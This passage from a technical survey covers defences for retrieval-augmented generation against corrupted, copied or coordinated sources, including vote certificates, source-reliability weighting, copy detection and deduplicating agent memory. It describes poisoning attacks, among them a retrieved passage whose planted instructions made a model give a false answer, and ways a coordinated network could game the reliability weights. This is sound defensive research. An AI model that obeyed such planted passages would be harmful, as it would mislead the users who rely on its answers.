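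For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes the answer with the most votes. Free-text answers are harder to count because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG has two methods for free text. The simpler one extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer and discards the rare ones. The model then answers the question again from the remaining keywords, without seeing any passages. For short answers, a keyword had to appear in at least three answers or in 20% of the answers given, whichever was lower. With ten passages, the threshold is at most two answers, so two corrupted passages that agree can always get their keyword onto the list. A higher threshold gives more protection but discards more correct keywords.

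The other method combines the groups' predictions while the model is writing. For each next token, the model calculates probabilities from every group, and RobustRAG adds them up. One group can add at most 1 to a token's total. If the highest total exceeds the second highest by more than a set margin, RobustRAG writes the token with the highest total. Otherwise it writes the token the model would have chosen without any passages.

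Because each passage has limited influence, Xiang and colleagues can prove that some answers will not change under attack. In a simple vote, k′ corrupted passages cannot change the result if

v₁ − v₂ > k′,

where v₁ and v₂ are the votes that the honest passages give to the leading answer and the runner-up.

Suppose that two of ten passages are corrupted. Of the eight uncorrupted ones, seven give the right answer and one gives a wrong answer, a lead of six. The attacker can add only two votes to the wrong answer, so the right answer still wins 7 to 3. If six passages are corrupted, the wrong answer wins 6 to 4 even if all four uncorrupted passages give the right one. With ten passages, the guarantee cannot cover more than four corrupted ones, and in the tests certified accuracy fell to zero at five. Irrelevant passages weaken the guarantee further because they cast no vote, which reduces the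 lead.

The certificate is a way to evaluate the defence in advance. Calculating it requires honest passages and the correct answer, which an operator answering a live question does not have. An operator who sees only the final vote needs a wider lead, because each corrupted passage may have moved a vote from one answer to another. The result is then safe only if the lead is more than 2k′. For example, a vote of 8 to 2 is safe against two corrupted passages but not three.

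Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with models from 2023, including Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. With one corrupted passage in ten, certified accuracy was 69 to 71% on multiple-choice questions and 26 to 38% on short-answer questions. Accuracy against actual attacks was higher than the guaranteed level. In one attack, a passage contained instructions to give a false answer. Llama 2 gave that answer to 97 of 100 news questions with standard RAG, and to 12 when RobustRAG counted keywords. RobustRAG's accuracy was 64% with or without the attack, although the guarantee covered only 34% of the questions. The defence took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as standard RAG. Because it reads passages one at a time, it is also unsuitable for questions that combine facts from two passages.

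The guarantee holds only up to a set number of corrupted passages, but one publisher can supply many passages. Xiang and colleagues expect few corrupted passages in web search, because an attacker is unlikely to control all the top-ranked websites. Coordinated networks such as Pravda, which publish on many domains, make this assumption less safe. If one dishonest network supplies six of ten results, a certificate for two corrupted passages gives no protection. The same can happen without an attacker when six outlets copy one mistaken report. To make the guarantee apply to sources, an operator would have to remove the copies before the vote or estimate the effective number of sources.

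### Reliability estimated from agreement

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) presents RA-RAG, a system that counts votes by source and gives some sources more weight than others. The operator decides what counts as a source, such as a website or a social media account. RA-RAG searches each source separately and gets one answer from each. It replaces an answer with "I don't know" if the source's documents don't support it, and groups answers that mean the same thing. It then returns the answer with the greatest total weight.

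RA-RAG calculates the weights from a set of check questions, with no human fact-checking. All sources start with equal weight, so the first vote on each question is a plain majority vote. A source's reliability, w, is the share of its answers that match the winning ones. With N sources, RA-RAG gives each a new weight of

v = N · w − 1

and votes again, repeating this until the weights settle. With nine sources, one that matches the winners 90% of the time gets a weight of 7.1, and one that matches them 10% of the time gets −0.1. When a user asks a question, RA-RAG consults the most reliable sources first and stops once four of them have given an answer.

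For their hardest test, Hwang and colleagues created nine artificial sources. Reliable sources had true information 90% of the time and adversarial ones 10% of the time, and each source covered about 60% of the questions. The table shows the share of correct answers on Natural Questions with Llama 2 7B.

| Adversarial sources out of nine | Standard RAG | RobustRAG | Plain vote by source | RA-RAG | Vote with known reliabilities |
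|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.560 | 0.678 | 0.744 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.475 | 0.613 | 0.719 | 0.725 | 0.735 |
| 3 | 0.408 | 0.531 | 0.686 | 0.715 | 0.718 |
| 4 | 0.345 | 0.444 | 0.632 | 0.693 | 0.698 |
| 5 | 0.287 | 0.355 | 0.554 | 0.670 | 0.667 |
| 6 | 0.228 | 0.269 | 0.445 | 0.625 | 0.628 |
| 7 | 0.168 | 0.192 | 0.312 | 0.552 | 0.555 |

RA-RAG is no more accurate than a plain vote when there is one adversarial source, but its accuracy falls much less as more are added. With Llama 3 8B, from 2024, the plain vote's accuracy fell from 0.740 to 0.327 and RA-RAG's from 0.737 to 0.558. RA-RAG does almost as well as a vote that uses the true reliabilities. RobustRAG did worse than the plain vote throughout, perhaps partly because it read ten passages from a pooled search, where a source could have three documents with the same answer and so vote three times.

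Although the method begins with a majority vote, it can cope with seven unreliable sources out of nine because these sources did not coordinate. Hwang and colleagues wrote nine wrong answers to each question, and each source with false information picked one at random. The false votes were therefore scattered, and two reliable sources that agreed could often win. Sources that copy each other or share an owner would give the same wrong answer.

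Suppose five of nine sources belong to one network and publish the same falsehood on half of the check questions. The other four are independent and right 90% of the time. The network wins every first vote, so each of its sources gets a reliability of 1. The independent sources can match the winning answer only when the network is right, so their reliability is 0.45. Each network source then gets a weight of 8, and each independent source about 3. When the network publishes a falsehood and all four independent sources are right, a plain vote favours the falsehood by 5 to 4, but the weighted vote favours it by 40 to 12. Further rounds don't help, because the network keeps winning. If RA-RAG stops after four answers, it may never consult an independent source.

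A coordinated network can win a vote with a minority of the sources. Five honest sources that each cover 60% of the questions and are right 90% of the time give an average of 2.7 correct answers per question. Four network sites that cover every question and agree on a false answer would usually outvote them. A manipulator could also earn a high reliability weight by publishing accurate pages on most subjects, then lie about the subject they want to influence.

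In a later addition to the paper, Hwang and colleagues applied the method to two politicians and an account on X that posts breaking news, using GPT-4o mini to check their claims against Google News results. The estimated share of true claims was 0.175 and 0.539 for the politicians and 0.660 for the account, compared with 0.165, 0.606 and 0.738 according to fact-checks. These are good estimates, but the claims were prominent enough for fact-checkers to have covered them, and the search results may have included the fact-checks. The method classified 93 to 95% of the politicians' claims correctly but only 80% of the account's posts, which dated from January 2025 and had less news coverage to check them against.

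### When a question has more than one right answer

A vote with a single winner can discard true answers. Someone who asks when Michael Jordan was born may mean the basketball player, born in 1963, or the professor of the same name, born in 1956. If four passages are about the player and one is about the professor, a majority vote treats the professor's birth year as an error.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, built RAMDocs, a test set that combines this kind of ambiguity with false information. Its 500 questions have 2.2 correct answers on average, each supported by one to three documents. Each question also comes with up to two documents in which a wrong answer replaces the right one, and up to two irrelevant or low-quality documents. A response counts as correct only if it includes every right answer and none of the planted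 wrong ones.

MADAM-RAG assigns each document to a separate agent. The agents all use the same model, but each sees only its own document when it first answers. An aggregator then reads all the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation. The agents read this and can defend or revise their own answers. The debate ends when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds.

MADAM-RAG helped only a little on RAMDocs. In the April 2025 results, Llama 3.3 70B scored 34.4% with the debate and 32.6% with all the documents in one prompt, a difference of nine questions. The scores for Qwen2.5 72B were 26.4% and 20.6%, and those for GPT-4o mini were 28.0% and 25.0%. The gains were 16 to 19 points on FaithEval, another test set with contradictory documents but only one correct answer per question. In a test with Llama on FaithEval, adding the aggregator raised accuracy by 19 points,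 while allowing up to three rounds of discussion instead of one raised it by 5.3 points.

MADAM-RAG's debate has no step for recognising copies. If a false document appears three times, each copy gets its own agent, and the aggregator receives the same answer from all three. In a separate test, each question had two correct answers, each supported by one document, and Wang and colleagues added as many as three documents that supported the same wrong answer. MADAM-RAG's score fell as they added more, but it still did better than the other methods, whose scores fell by 46%.

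*EvidentialRAG*, from July 2026, uses a formula to decide whether to give one answer, report a disagreement or abstain. A small model reads each passage and assigns an amount of evidence, e, to each of M candidate answers. The system converts these amounts into a belief b in each answer and a remainder u for ignorance:

b = e / S, u = M / S, where S = M + the total evidence in the passage.

With two candidate answers, a passage with 8 units of evidence for answer A gives a belief in A of 0.8 and an ignorance of 0.2. The system combines the passages one at a time. When two passages support incompatible answers, it adds 60% of the conflict between them to the ignorance. It answers directly if the final ignorance is below 0.35, reports the disagreement if it is between 0.35 and 0.65, and abstains if it is above 0.65.

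With one such passage for A and an equally strong one for B, the formula gives an ignorance of 0.42, so the system reports a disagreement. But passages with the same answer reinforce each other even if they are copies, and the result depends on the order in which the system combines them. If there are two copies of the passage for A and the system adds the passage for B last, the ignorance is 0.47 and the system still reports the disagreement. If the passage for B comes first or second, the ignorance is 0.22 and the system answers A without reporting the disagreement.

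The tests used Llama 3 models from 2024. On questions with ambiguous or contradictory search results, 34.8% of EvidentialRAG's responses contained an unsupported or contradicted statement, compared with 45.3% for Corrective RAG, a method that checks the quality of the search results and tries to correct them. EvidentialRAG acknowledged 51.2% of the conflicts, compared with 35.2% for Corrective RAG. It also abstained more often, in 39.2% of cases compared with 25.1%. This probably explains part of the improvement, but it can't explain all of it, because EvidentialRAG's factual accuracy score was also higher, at 47.1 compared with 38.5. On ordinary questions the two methods scored about the same.

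### Ratings from outside the search results

When a system rates sources by how well they agree with one another, a coordinated group can raise its own score. Outside ratings avoid this problem. Media Bias/Fact Check rates news outlets for political bias and factual accuracy, and NewsGuard rates their reliability. PolitiFact judges individual claims, and researchers can use its verdicts to calculate how often a politician is right.

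A RAG system can use ratings to exclude documents, to rank them or to inform the generator. It can also apply them inside the generator, as in *CrAM* (Deng and colleagues, 2024), which reduces the model's attention to documents with low credibility scores. Attention determines how strongly each part of the prompt affects the next word. Suppose that a false document gets 60% of the attention and a true one 40%, and that their credibility scores are 0.2 and 0.8. Multiplying attention by credibility and rescaling gives the false document 27% and the true one 73%. This requires access to the model's internals, so it does not work with a commercial model behind an API. Hwang and colleagues object that CrAM judges credibility from the model's own knowledge, though retrieval is meant to make up for the limits of that knowledge.

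In 2025, Ge, Wu and colleagues compared the other three uses in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*. Their test set, CONFACT, contains 611 fact-checked claims for which GPT-4 found both supporting and refuting pages among Google's top ten results in September 2024. People confirmed the conflict for 287 of them. One claim was that Paul Pogba had retired from international football because of remarks by the French president. Iran's Mehr News Agency carried the report, while the BBC wrote that Pogba called it fake and planned to sue.

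The table gives results for the 287 confirmed conflicts, with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. The score is macro-F1, which weights true and false claims equally, although most of the claims are false.

| Use of ratings | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, direct answer | 63.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| None, majority vote over passages | 49.1 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Exclude low-rated sources | 63.0 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
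| Add credibility to the ranking score | 60.5 | 61.7 | 64.1 |
| Describe each source in the prompt | 66.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |

The majority vote was correct on 82.9% of claims, barely more than the 82.2% that would come from labelling every claim false. The low macro-F1 shows that voting rarely labelled a true claim as true.

Describing the sources in the prompt gave the best results, but the gains over a direct answer were only 0.3 to 2.7 points, too small to be conclusive with 287 claims. Ge and colleagues report a gain of 10 points for Llama 3.1 on the full set of 611 claims, but with the same type of prompt, their scores show a gain of at most about three. Adding credibility to the ranking score lowered the results for all three models. Ge and colleagues explain that the most credible page does not always contain the relevant evidence. They also warn that excluding low-rated sources can remove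 the misleading page that a model needs to see to refute it.

Ratings also don't cover every source. When Media Bias/Fact Check had no rating for a source, Ge and colleagues tried adding a background note that a language model had written from search results, but saw no clear improvement. New sites are a particular problem because a network of them can appear in chatbots' answers before anyone has rated it. Excluding unrated sites would block such a network, but also small and new outlets, which may be the only ones to have covered a local story.

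A source with a good rating can still publish inaccurate articles. Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged only 30% of the misleading sources in CONFACT as unreliable, so a filter based on its ratings would have let most of them through. Official pages can also be out of date. A filter that works on individual facts, such as the one in *ReliableRAG*, can reject one statement without rejecting the whole outlet.

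Raters can be biased too, and people disagree about how to rate political outlets. If an operator relies on one rater, that rater's mistakes can affect every answer. Ordinary readers may not be a good alternative. The people who labelled CONFACT rated 95.8% of the mainstream news sources as credible or neutral, and Ge and colleagues concluded that the labellers often overestimated these sources' reliability.

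A site can also benefit from a publication's good reputation by imitating it, as when chatbots confuse established publications with Russian lookalikes. Matching ratings to web addresses rather than to names in the text would prevent many of these errors, but it would not help when a reputable site repeats a false claim, as when Wikipedia articles cited Pravda domains.

In May 2026, NewsGuard announced labels for the sources in ChatGPT and Gemini answers. A browser extension displays the labels, so they can warn the reader about a cited page but don't change which pages the chatbot retrieves or relies on. If the chatbot repeats a false claim without citing its source, no label appears for that source.

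### Several agents reading one feed

An operator can also have several agents read the same material and vote on what it means. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, using five agents that ran the same model and read the same social media feed. Other agents had selected and arranged truthful posts to suggest a rumour without stating it. In one case, the feed placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet near the start of the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and later reported his death. All five agents accepted that he was the first victim, although this claim appeared in none of the posts.

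The full experiment covered 1,090 rumours about six news events and 14 models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families. A majority of the five agents accepted the rumour in 59.6 to 75.0% of cases, depending on the group of models. When Hu and colleagues had a judge model review the feed and the agents' reports, it accepted 57.7 to 69.5%. A rumour here is a claim that no single post established, but it may still be true, so the rates measure how often the agents went beyond the evidence rather than how often they were wrong.

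The agents' agreement added little evidence because they ran the same model on the same posts. A vote among independent agents would not have solved the problem either, because voting reduces errors only when each voter is right more often than wrong. Single agents accepted the rumours about 70 to 74% of the time. If five independent agents each have a 70% chance of accepting a rumour, a majority will accept it 84% of the time.

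Source ratings would not have helped, because the posts were truthful and the error was in the connection between them. RobustRAG might have avoided some of these errors by processing each post separately, but it would also have missed valid conclusions that require combining two posts.

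## Finding copies and counting each source once

When a system takes a vote among retrieved passages, a source that supplies several passages gets several votes. An operator can prevent this by finding the copies and counting each source once. Copies can be hard to identify because two accurate outlets often say the same thing independently, and a copy can be entirely reworded. Counting each group of related reports only once can also discard real evidence.

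### Shared mistakes as a sign of copying

Two students who give the same right answers in a test may both have studied, but two who give the same odd wrong answers have probably copied. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, applied this reasoning to databases and websites. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, describe a statistical version, which they first published in 2009. Their example has five sources that list where five computer scientists work:

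| Researcher | Source A | Source B | Source C | Source D | Source E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
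| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

Five sources list the employers of several researchers, and only source A is right about all of them. D and E copied from C, and E made an error while copying. A majority vote over all five sources gets DeWitt, Carey and Halevy wrong. Without D and E, the vote gets everyone right except Carey, for whom A, B and C each list a different employer. A's better record on the other researchers then breaks the tie in A's favor.

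To find the copiers, the method compares how likely each pair's agreement would be with and without copying. Let A₁ and A₂ be the accuracies of two sources, n the number of possible false values for each fact, and c the share of its values that a copier copies. If the sources are independent, then for each fact

P(same true value) = A₁A₂ and P(same false value) = (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)/n.

If the second source copies from the first, these become

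P(same true value) = cA₁ + (1 − c)A₁A₂ and

P(same false value) = c(1 − A₁) + (1 − c)(1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)/n.

If two sources are each right 90% of the time, with n = 5 and c = 0.8, each true value they share multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.09, while each false value they share multiplies them by about 40. Each fact on which they differ multiplies the odds by 1 − c, or 0.2.

In the table, C and D share two true values and three false ones. With an accuracy of 0.4 for both, the same settings put the odds of copying at more than 1,500 to 1. A and B also agree on three researchers, but all three values are true, and Dong and colleagues calculate a probability of 0.92 that these two are independent. (They give c as 0.2, but their arithmetic uses 0.8. With 0.2, the probability would be only 0.56.)

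The calculation depends on which values are true, which the operator doesn't yet know. The method therefore starts with provisional values and uses them to calculate each source's accuracy and the probability of copying. It then recalculates which values are true, giving less weight to copied ones, and repeats the process. A copier's vote still counts for values that it probably added itself.

This procedure can go wrong if its first estimates are poor. If it took the majority's answers as true, C's three mistakes would count as correct. A and B would then share two "false" values, for DeWitt and Halevy, and would look like the copiers. Using probabilities instead of true-or-false labels should reduce the problem, but a large group of copiers could still distort the first estimates.

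The formula also assumes that independent sources spread their errors evenly over the n false values. A popular misconception breaks this assumption because many people repeat it without copying one another. Shared errors are also weaker evidence of copying for yes-or-no claims, because only one false answer is possible. In the example above, a shared error would then multiply the odds by about 8 instead of 40.

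Berti-Equille and colleagues tried the idea on 24,364 listings of computer science books from 876 online bookstores. They found 471 pairs of stores that were very likely dependent, among pairs that listed at least ten of the same books. They warn that a source may copy on only one subject, and that outdated values need separate treatment because two sites may share an old address when both are slow to update. A RAG system usually has less data to compare than the bookstore study had, because one search returns a few passages about one question. To detect copying from shared mistakes, an operator would have to extract claims from the whole index and compare outlets across many subjects.

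### How much news is copied

Comparing the text itself requires only two articles. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* applies this method to a random sample of 200,000 English news articles published by 6,877 outlets between 2017 and 2019. The researchers split the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping five-word sequences. They linked two articles from different outlets if an estimated 60% or more of the pair's distinct sequences appeared in both. They then joined linked articles into copy chains.

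The detector linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy from another outlet. Most of the 12,243 chains involved two outlets, but 165 involved more than ten. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and so left out many articles' near-copies.

The researchers labelled 150 linked pairs by type of copying, using an AI assistant to draft the labels. Fifty-two were news agency stories, 40 were shared between papers with the same owner, 22 were other licensed content, eight came from press releases and one came from an aggregator. The remaining 27 were false matches caused by standard text such as login pages. Removing lines that appeared in at least 20 articles raised the share of correct links to 97%, while the overall figure stayed at 18.9%. Copying in the news therefore comes mostly from ordinary business, and a RAG system will retrieve copies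 even when nobody is trying to mislead it.

### Reprints, rewrites and notes about the source

The same study tested how four models judge claims that appear in several reports. Each claim was a single sentence about an invented person, such as where they were born, so the models had no knowledge of it from training. Each report carried the name of an invented outlet. The table shows how often each model accepted 80 false claims as true.

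| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Ten copies | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Ten copies, with the same note | 51% | 57% | 20% | 0% |
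| Three copies, with a table of their origins | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |

Three reprints raised phi4's acceptance rate from 21% to 90%, although the second and third added no evidence. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so the figures measure how far reports persuade the models, not how well the models detect false claims. When phi4 could answer "Unsure" as well as "True" or "False", it still accepted 33% of the claims after one report and 96% after three copies, so the forced choice does not explain the effect.

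Both repetition and outlet names affected whether the models accepted a claim. Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet. Both Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three, and the researchers could not fully explain why. Phi4 still accepted 93% when seven unrelated reports surrounded three copies, so prompt length does not explain its drop.

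The note identified all the reports as reprints of one wire story. A model that used this information correctly would accept a claim about as often as after one report, but none did. Llama and phi4 showed no significant change. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, changed the most, but its acceptance rate fell from 76% to 0%, well below the 64% for a single report with no note. It also rejected every true claim that came with the note. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim, so a mistaken note could lead it to reject accurate news. Flash overcorrected in the same way with ten copies but not with three.

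For Llama and Flash, a simple table listing each report's outlet and original wire story worked better than the note. The table had no significant effect on phi4. Operators using models like these would do better to remove the copies than to describe them in the prompt.

### Detecting reworded copies

Removing copies requires a detector that recognises them. The researchers cut the agency credit, the first line and the last 30% from 200 articles, as a client newspaper might. The text detector linked 92% of these edited copies to the originals. When phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each reworded all 200 articles, the detector linked none of the reworded copies to the originals.

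A rewrite usually keeps the names and numbers, however, while a second reporter tends to bring in new ones, such as another witness or a different estimate of the cost. The researchers therefore built an entity-novelty test. Let E(o) be the set of names, dates, amounts and quotations in an earlier article, and E(r) the set in a later one. The novelty of the later article is

N = (items in E(r) that are not in E(o)) / (all items in E(r)),

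and the test treats the article as a copy if N is below 0.4. If a later article has 12 such items and three are new, its novelty is 0.25, which makes it a copy. With eight new items, its novelty would be 0.67, and the test would keep it as a separate report.

The test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, 90% of Flash's and 81% of Llama's. It caught 74% when phi4 was told to add invented details to make the copy look like original reporting. It wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs that two of the researchers had labelled as independent reports of the same event. An ordinary word-overlap score that gives rare words more weight separated the rewrites from these independent reports about equally well. Including quotations did not improve the test.

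The test did much worse on real journalism, recognising only 17% of 63 pairs in which both articles came from the same source, such as a press release. A journalist who rewrites a press release often adds names and figures, so the result looks like independent reporting. The researchers had excluded pairs with substantial text in common, so the 17% applies only to articles whose wording had already changed a lot. More obvious copies would be easier to catch, but a system that used both detectors would still count many dependent articles as separate sources.

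The test can also merge articles that disagree. An article reporting that a minister confirmed a plan may contain the same names and dates as one reporting that she denied it.

### Showing one report from each chain

With a copy detector, the system can show the model only the earliest report from each copy chain. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* tests this in a system that reads a stream of news and decides which claims to learn. A RAG system makes a similar decision when it judges a claim from retrieved reports.

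The researchers inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran both detectors on them. They placed lies in chains of real reprints, in groups of ten rewrites, or in two articles that represented outlets coordinating without copying. The judge model received only the outlet's name and the sentence with the claim.

| Reports shown to the judge | True claims accepted | Lies in reprints | Lies in rewrites | Lies in rewrites with invented details | Coordinated lies |
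|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4, all reports | 51% | 57% | 67% | 67% | 62% |
| phi4, one per chain | 49% | 9% | 14% | 34% | 61% |
| Llama 3.2, all reports | 34% | 56% | 62% | 62% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2, one per chain | 24% | 7% | 9% | 25% | 30% |
| No judge, accept after two chains | 50% | 1% | 10% | 45% | 99% |

For phi4, the defence removed most of the copied lies and lowered acceptance of true claims by 2.4 points. For Llama, acceptance of true claims fell by about ten points, because repetition had also led it to accept many of them. The result for reprints is partly circular, since the researchers had used the same text detector to find those chains. The result for rewrites doesn't have this problem.

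An earlier simulation with all four judges gave smaller gains. It used the text detector's measured success rate on edited reprints and assumed that misses were independent. One report per chain then lowered the share of copied lies accepted by 10 to 24 points, at an average cost of at most 4.2 points of truths. The main difficulty was the number of copies. A detector that catches each copy 92% of the time will miss at least one of ten with probability

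1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57,

and a single missed copy looks like a second source. In the generated rewrites, misses clustered. The entity-novelty test missed at least one copy in only 15% of the groups, compared with the 46% that independent misses would have produced. These came from 20 original articles and one rewriting model, so an attacker who tried many versions might do better.

Removing copies helped Flash least in the simulation because it already accepted most claims after one report, and one report remains after the copies are removed.

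### When counting once discards evidence

Keeping one report per source is right for exact copies, but separate retellings of one witness's account can each add some evidence. Shao and colleagues measured what a model loses when it has to ignore every retelling after the first.

They generated 2,976 artificial cases, each with a hidden yes-or-no answer and two sources. A source forms one reading of the answer, which is right with probability a. It then issues three reports, each of which reverses the reading with probability e. A single report is therefore right with probability

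r = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

Shao and colleagues kept r at 0.65 and changed a and e to vary the dependence. At dependence 0, the reading is always right and each of the six reports has an independent 35% chance of error, even though the reports carry only two source labels. At dependence 1, a source's three reports always agree, whether right or wrong.

Because the prompt gives all these numbers, there is one correct probability for each case:

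b = πL₁ / [πL₁ + (1 − π)L₀].

π is the initial probability that the answer is yes, and L₁ and L₀ are the probabilities of getting these six reports if the answer is yes or no, respectively. Each L is the product of two sums, one for each source. Each sum adds the probability that the source's reading was right and led to its reports to the probability that the reading was wrong and led to those same reports.

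Each model answered every case with and without a count-once instruction. The instruction was to take each source and "use only its earliest original report and count it once". The table gives the average squared distance from the correct probability, so lower is better. The first three rows are calculated from the rules, without a model.

| Method | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
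| Count all six reports as independent | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Keep each source's first report | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
| One majority vote per source | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, no instruction | 0.0139 | 0.0185 | 0.0221 | 0.0312 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, count-once instruction | 0.0434 | 0.0251 | 0.0126 | 0.0010 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol answered almost perfectly without the instruction. When they received it, they followed the rule in all 2,976 cases and so made the rule's error. At dependence 0, their average squared distance rose by 0.044, equivalent to a typical error of about 21 percentage points, because the instruction told them to ignore four informative reports they had been using. At dependence 1, the ignored reports were redundant, so the instruction changed nothing.

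Haiku did need help with copies. At dependence 1, it gave three matching reports from one source the weight of 2.9 independent ones, so the instruction removed nearly all its error. At dependence 0, the same instruction tripled the error. The instruction began to help more than it hurt somewhere between dependence 0.3 and 0.6.

A model can benefit from the rule even if it rarely follows it. At dependence 0, the smaller GPT-6 Luna followed the rule in only 165 of 744 cases, and in 164 of those the rule's answer equaled the initial probability. Yet the instruction reduced Luna's error by 0.014, because Luna had previously stayed too close to the initial probability and the instruction moved its answers in the right direction.

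A gentler note avoided most of the harm. It explained that copies add nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that the model should neither overcount nor undercount. The note never raised any of the four models' average error by more than 0.0002. But it helped Haiku much less with full copies, reducing the error by 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the count-once instruction. Grouping the reports under source headings had almost no effect.

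An operator can compare the two prompts on real questions with known answers. For each prompt, the operator asks the model for the probability p that each claim is true, then averages (p − y)², where y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The difference between the two averages estimates how much the instruction helps, even if the operator doesn't know how dependent the passages are.

### The first report or one vote per source

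The table also shows that taking a majority vote within each source is more accurate than keeping only its first report at every level of dependence below 1. Suppose that yes and no start out equally likely and that the dependence is 0.3. One source gives three reports for yes, and the other gives two for yes and one for no. The correct probability of yes is 0.84. A majority vote within each source gives 0.78, because it counts both sources as yes. Keeping the first report also gives 0.78 if the second source's first report was yes, but it gives 0.50 if that report was no, because the sources then appear to disagree.

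Shao and colleagues calculated the error of the majority rule but did not test an instruction based on it. A model that follows instructions as closely as Opus and Sol do should have about the same error as the rule has in the table, which is higher than the error of these two models with no instruction.

Keeping the first report also lets whoever controls the order decide which report counts. In a RAG system, the "first" report may be the one the retriever ranks highest, or the one with the earliest date on the page, and a publisher can influence both. Neither keeping the first report nor following the majority suits breaking news well. If an agency corrects a death toll after 20 outlets have printed the old figure, the first report and the majority of reports both contain the error.

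The two rules give the same result for exact reprints, because the copies never disagree. The choice between the rules matters when retellings differ, and the detectors in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* most often miss these cases.

### Latent sources in agent memory

The same problem occurs when several agents store notes in a shared memory. One agent may record a mistaken observation, a second may summarise it and a third may paraphrase the summary. A later search finds three notes that agree. If an agent saves a conclusion based on them, the next search finds four.

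*Beyond Memory Majority* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called CAMA that tries to infer the sources behind such notes without a label for each source. It retrieves ten notes, and a trained neural network spreads each one over up to six slots, which stand for separate pieces of underlying evidence. The network uses links that record which note came from which other note as a guide, but they don't decide the result, because two notes from one document may contain different evidence for one question and the same evidence for another.

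A slot's presence is the highest share that any single note assigns to it, so extra copies don't increase it. CAMA divides each presence by their total to get p, then calculates

effective number = 1 / Σp².

Suppose nine notes derive from one mistaken observation, a tenth is independent, and the network puts the nine entirely in one slot and the tenth entirely in another. Each slot has a presence of 1 and a p of 0.5, so the effective number is 2. CAMA also averages the support for an answer within each slot, so the nine notes together count about as much as the tenth, apart from a weight for reliability.

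That leaves one source on each side. A second part of the system therefore decides whether to search again with a different query, follow a recorded link back to an earlier note, or stop. Tracing two notes back to the same earlier note can show that they come from a single source. The system can take up to three such steps.

Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash on one memory benchmark, CAMA found the correct answer in 71.2% of the cases where dependent notes outnumbered the evidence for that answer. A majority vote scored 33.5%, and MADAM-RAG, the debate between agents, scored 60.7%. CAMA's score fell to 48.2% without the slots. It was 63.4% without guidance from the recorded links, so the network could infer much of the structure from the text. CAMA used about 14,600 tokens per question, compared with 3,200 for standard RAG and 28,900 for MADAM-RAG.

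These results come from artificially dependent notes, which Lin and colleagues made by paraphrasing and summarising other notes, recording the links as they did so. A network trained on such notes may do worse when an agent combines three documents or misremembers one. Agent systems have an advantage over web search here, because web publishers seldom supply records of their sources, but a developer can log where each note came from when the agent writes it. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, another 2026 paper, by Shao and colleagues, describes a design that uses such logs directly and retrieves one representative for each family of related notes.

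### Outlets that coordinate without copying

Two outlets can agree to publish a false claim and each write its own article, with different quotations and invented witnesses. Neither article derives from the other, so there is no copy to find. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, the combined detectors merged only 1% of such pairs. Phi4 accepted 62% of the coordinated lies when given all the reports and 61% when given one per chain. A rule that accepted any claim from two separate chains accepted 99% of these lies.

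Loosening the copy detector so that it merges more reports helps only a little. In a simulation with phi4, raising the detector's rate of wrongly merging independent reports from 5% to 30% reduced the share of coordinated lies accepted from 58% to 48%. It also reduced the share of true claims accepted from 49% to 42%, because the wrong merges removed real confirmation.

The older method of comparing shared mistakes could in principle detect this kind of dependence, since it ignores wording. Two outlets that repeatedly publish the same unusual falsehoods will look dependent even if they never share a sentence. But the operator needs many claims from both outlets and a reliable way to tell which are false. Shared political views can also produce similar errors without coordination, as Berti-Equille and colleagues point out for opinions.

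Other evidence comes from outside the articles, in ownership records, publication times and website registrations. For example, the 37 midterm campaign websites were registered at nearly the same time, which is far better evidence of a common operator than anything in their text. But two long-established outlets that coordinated on a single lie would leave neither this kind of evidence nor a history of shared mistakes.

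## Checking answers and evidence claim by claim

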